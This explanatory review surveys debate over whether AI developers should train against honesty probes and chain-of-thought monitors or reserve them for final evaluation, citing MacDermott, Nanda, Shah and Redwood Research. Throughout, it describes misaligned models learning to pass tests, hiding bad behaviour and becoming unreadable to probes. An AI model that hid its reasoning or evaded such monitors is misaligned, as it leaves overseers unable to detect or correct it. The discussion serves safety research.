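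If developers reward passing the test during training, misaligned systems will probably learn to pass, and the chance that the result is aligned stays near 10%. If they instead run the test only at the end and discard every failure, 9% of all systems are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This is the threshold version of quantilization, applied to whole training runs. Since 18% of runs pass, developers need 5.6 runs on average to get a pass, and no outcome becomes more than 5.6 times as likely as it was without the test.

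The advantage depends on having some good ideas and a reasonably good test. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that the ideas are likely to succeed or fail together, so repeated attempts may not help.

According to a reply to MacDermott, training on the measure can still be the better choice. If training raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless, the final system would have a 60% chance of being aligned, higher than the 50% from discarding failures, and developers would need only one run. The better choice therefore depends on how much training improves behaviour compared with how much it damages the test, which may differ for each measure.

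Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a broader case for such experiments. All training optimizes some proxy, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow rewards based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. He also doubts that current lie detectors are reliable enough to be worth protecting as a final test. He worries more about refitting the reward probe every hundred steps or so than about keeping it fixed. A new probe may still be able to read a model trained against one fixed probe, but constant refitting could teach the model to represent honesty in ways that no probe can read.

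Critics replied that developers need a detector kept out of training to tell whether behaviour has improved or is only better hidden. If developers train on the model's answers, they can still inspect its reasoning and activations, but if they also train on the activations, they have few independent sources of evidence left. Nanda answered that many kinds of detector can be built from activations, and that training against a linear probe may leave others intact. The finding that a probe keeps most of its accuracy when it is used only as a reward supports this hope, but it comes from one task where the intended cheating was easy to define.

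*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some of the available measures for training and the rest for evaluation, arguing that several strong and different training measures are harder to fool all at once. Shah and colleagues, who are more cautious, recommend monitoring a model during training but warn that using the monitor as a training signal could lead the model to hide bad behaviour.

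Developers can also train on a reserved measure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this happening with chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before answering. It warns that such mistakes can make safety evaluations seriously misleading. OpenAI made a similar mistake and found no easily measurable effect on how well its models' reasoning could be monitored. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* considers this finding moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because it rules out a large and obvious effect.

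For the honesty probe, the human labels are the most important measure to reserve. Developers who use the probe for selection or reward should also reserve a second detector, with a different design and different training data, and not use it at any stage that influences the model, including choosing which checkpoint to keep. If they have only one good detector and the resources for several training runs, MacDermott's argument is a reason to save it for the end.
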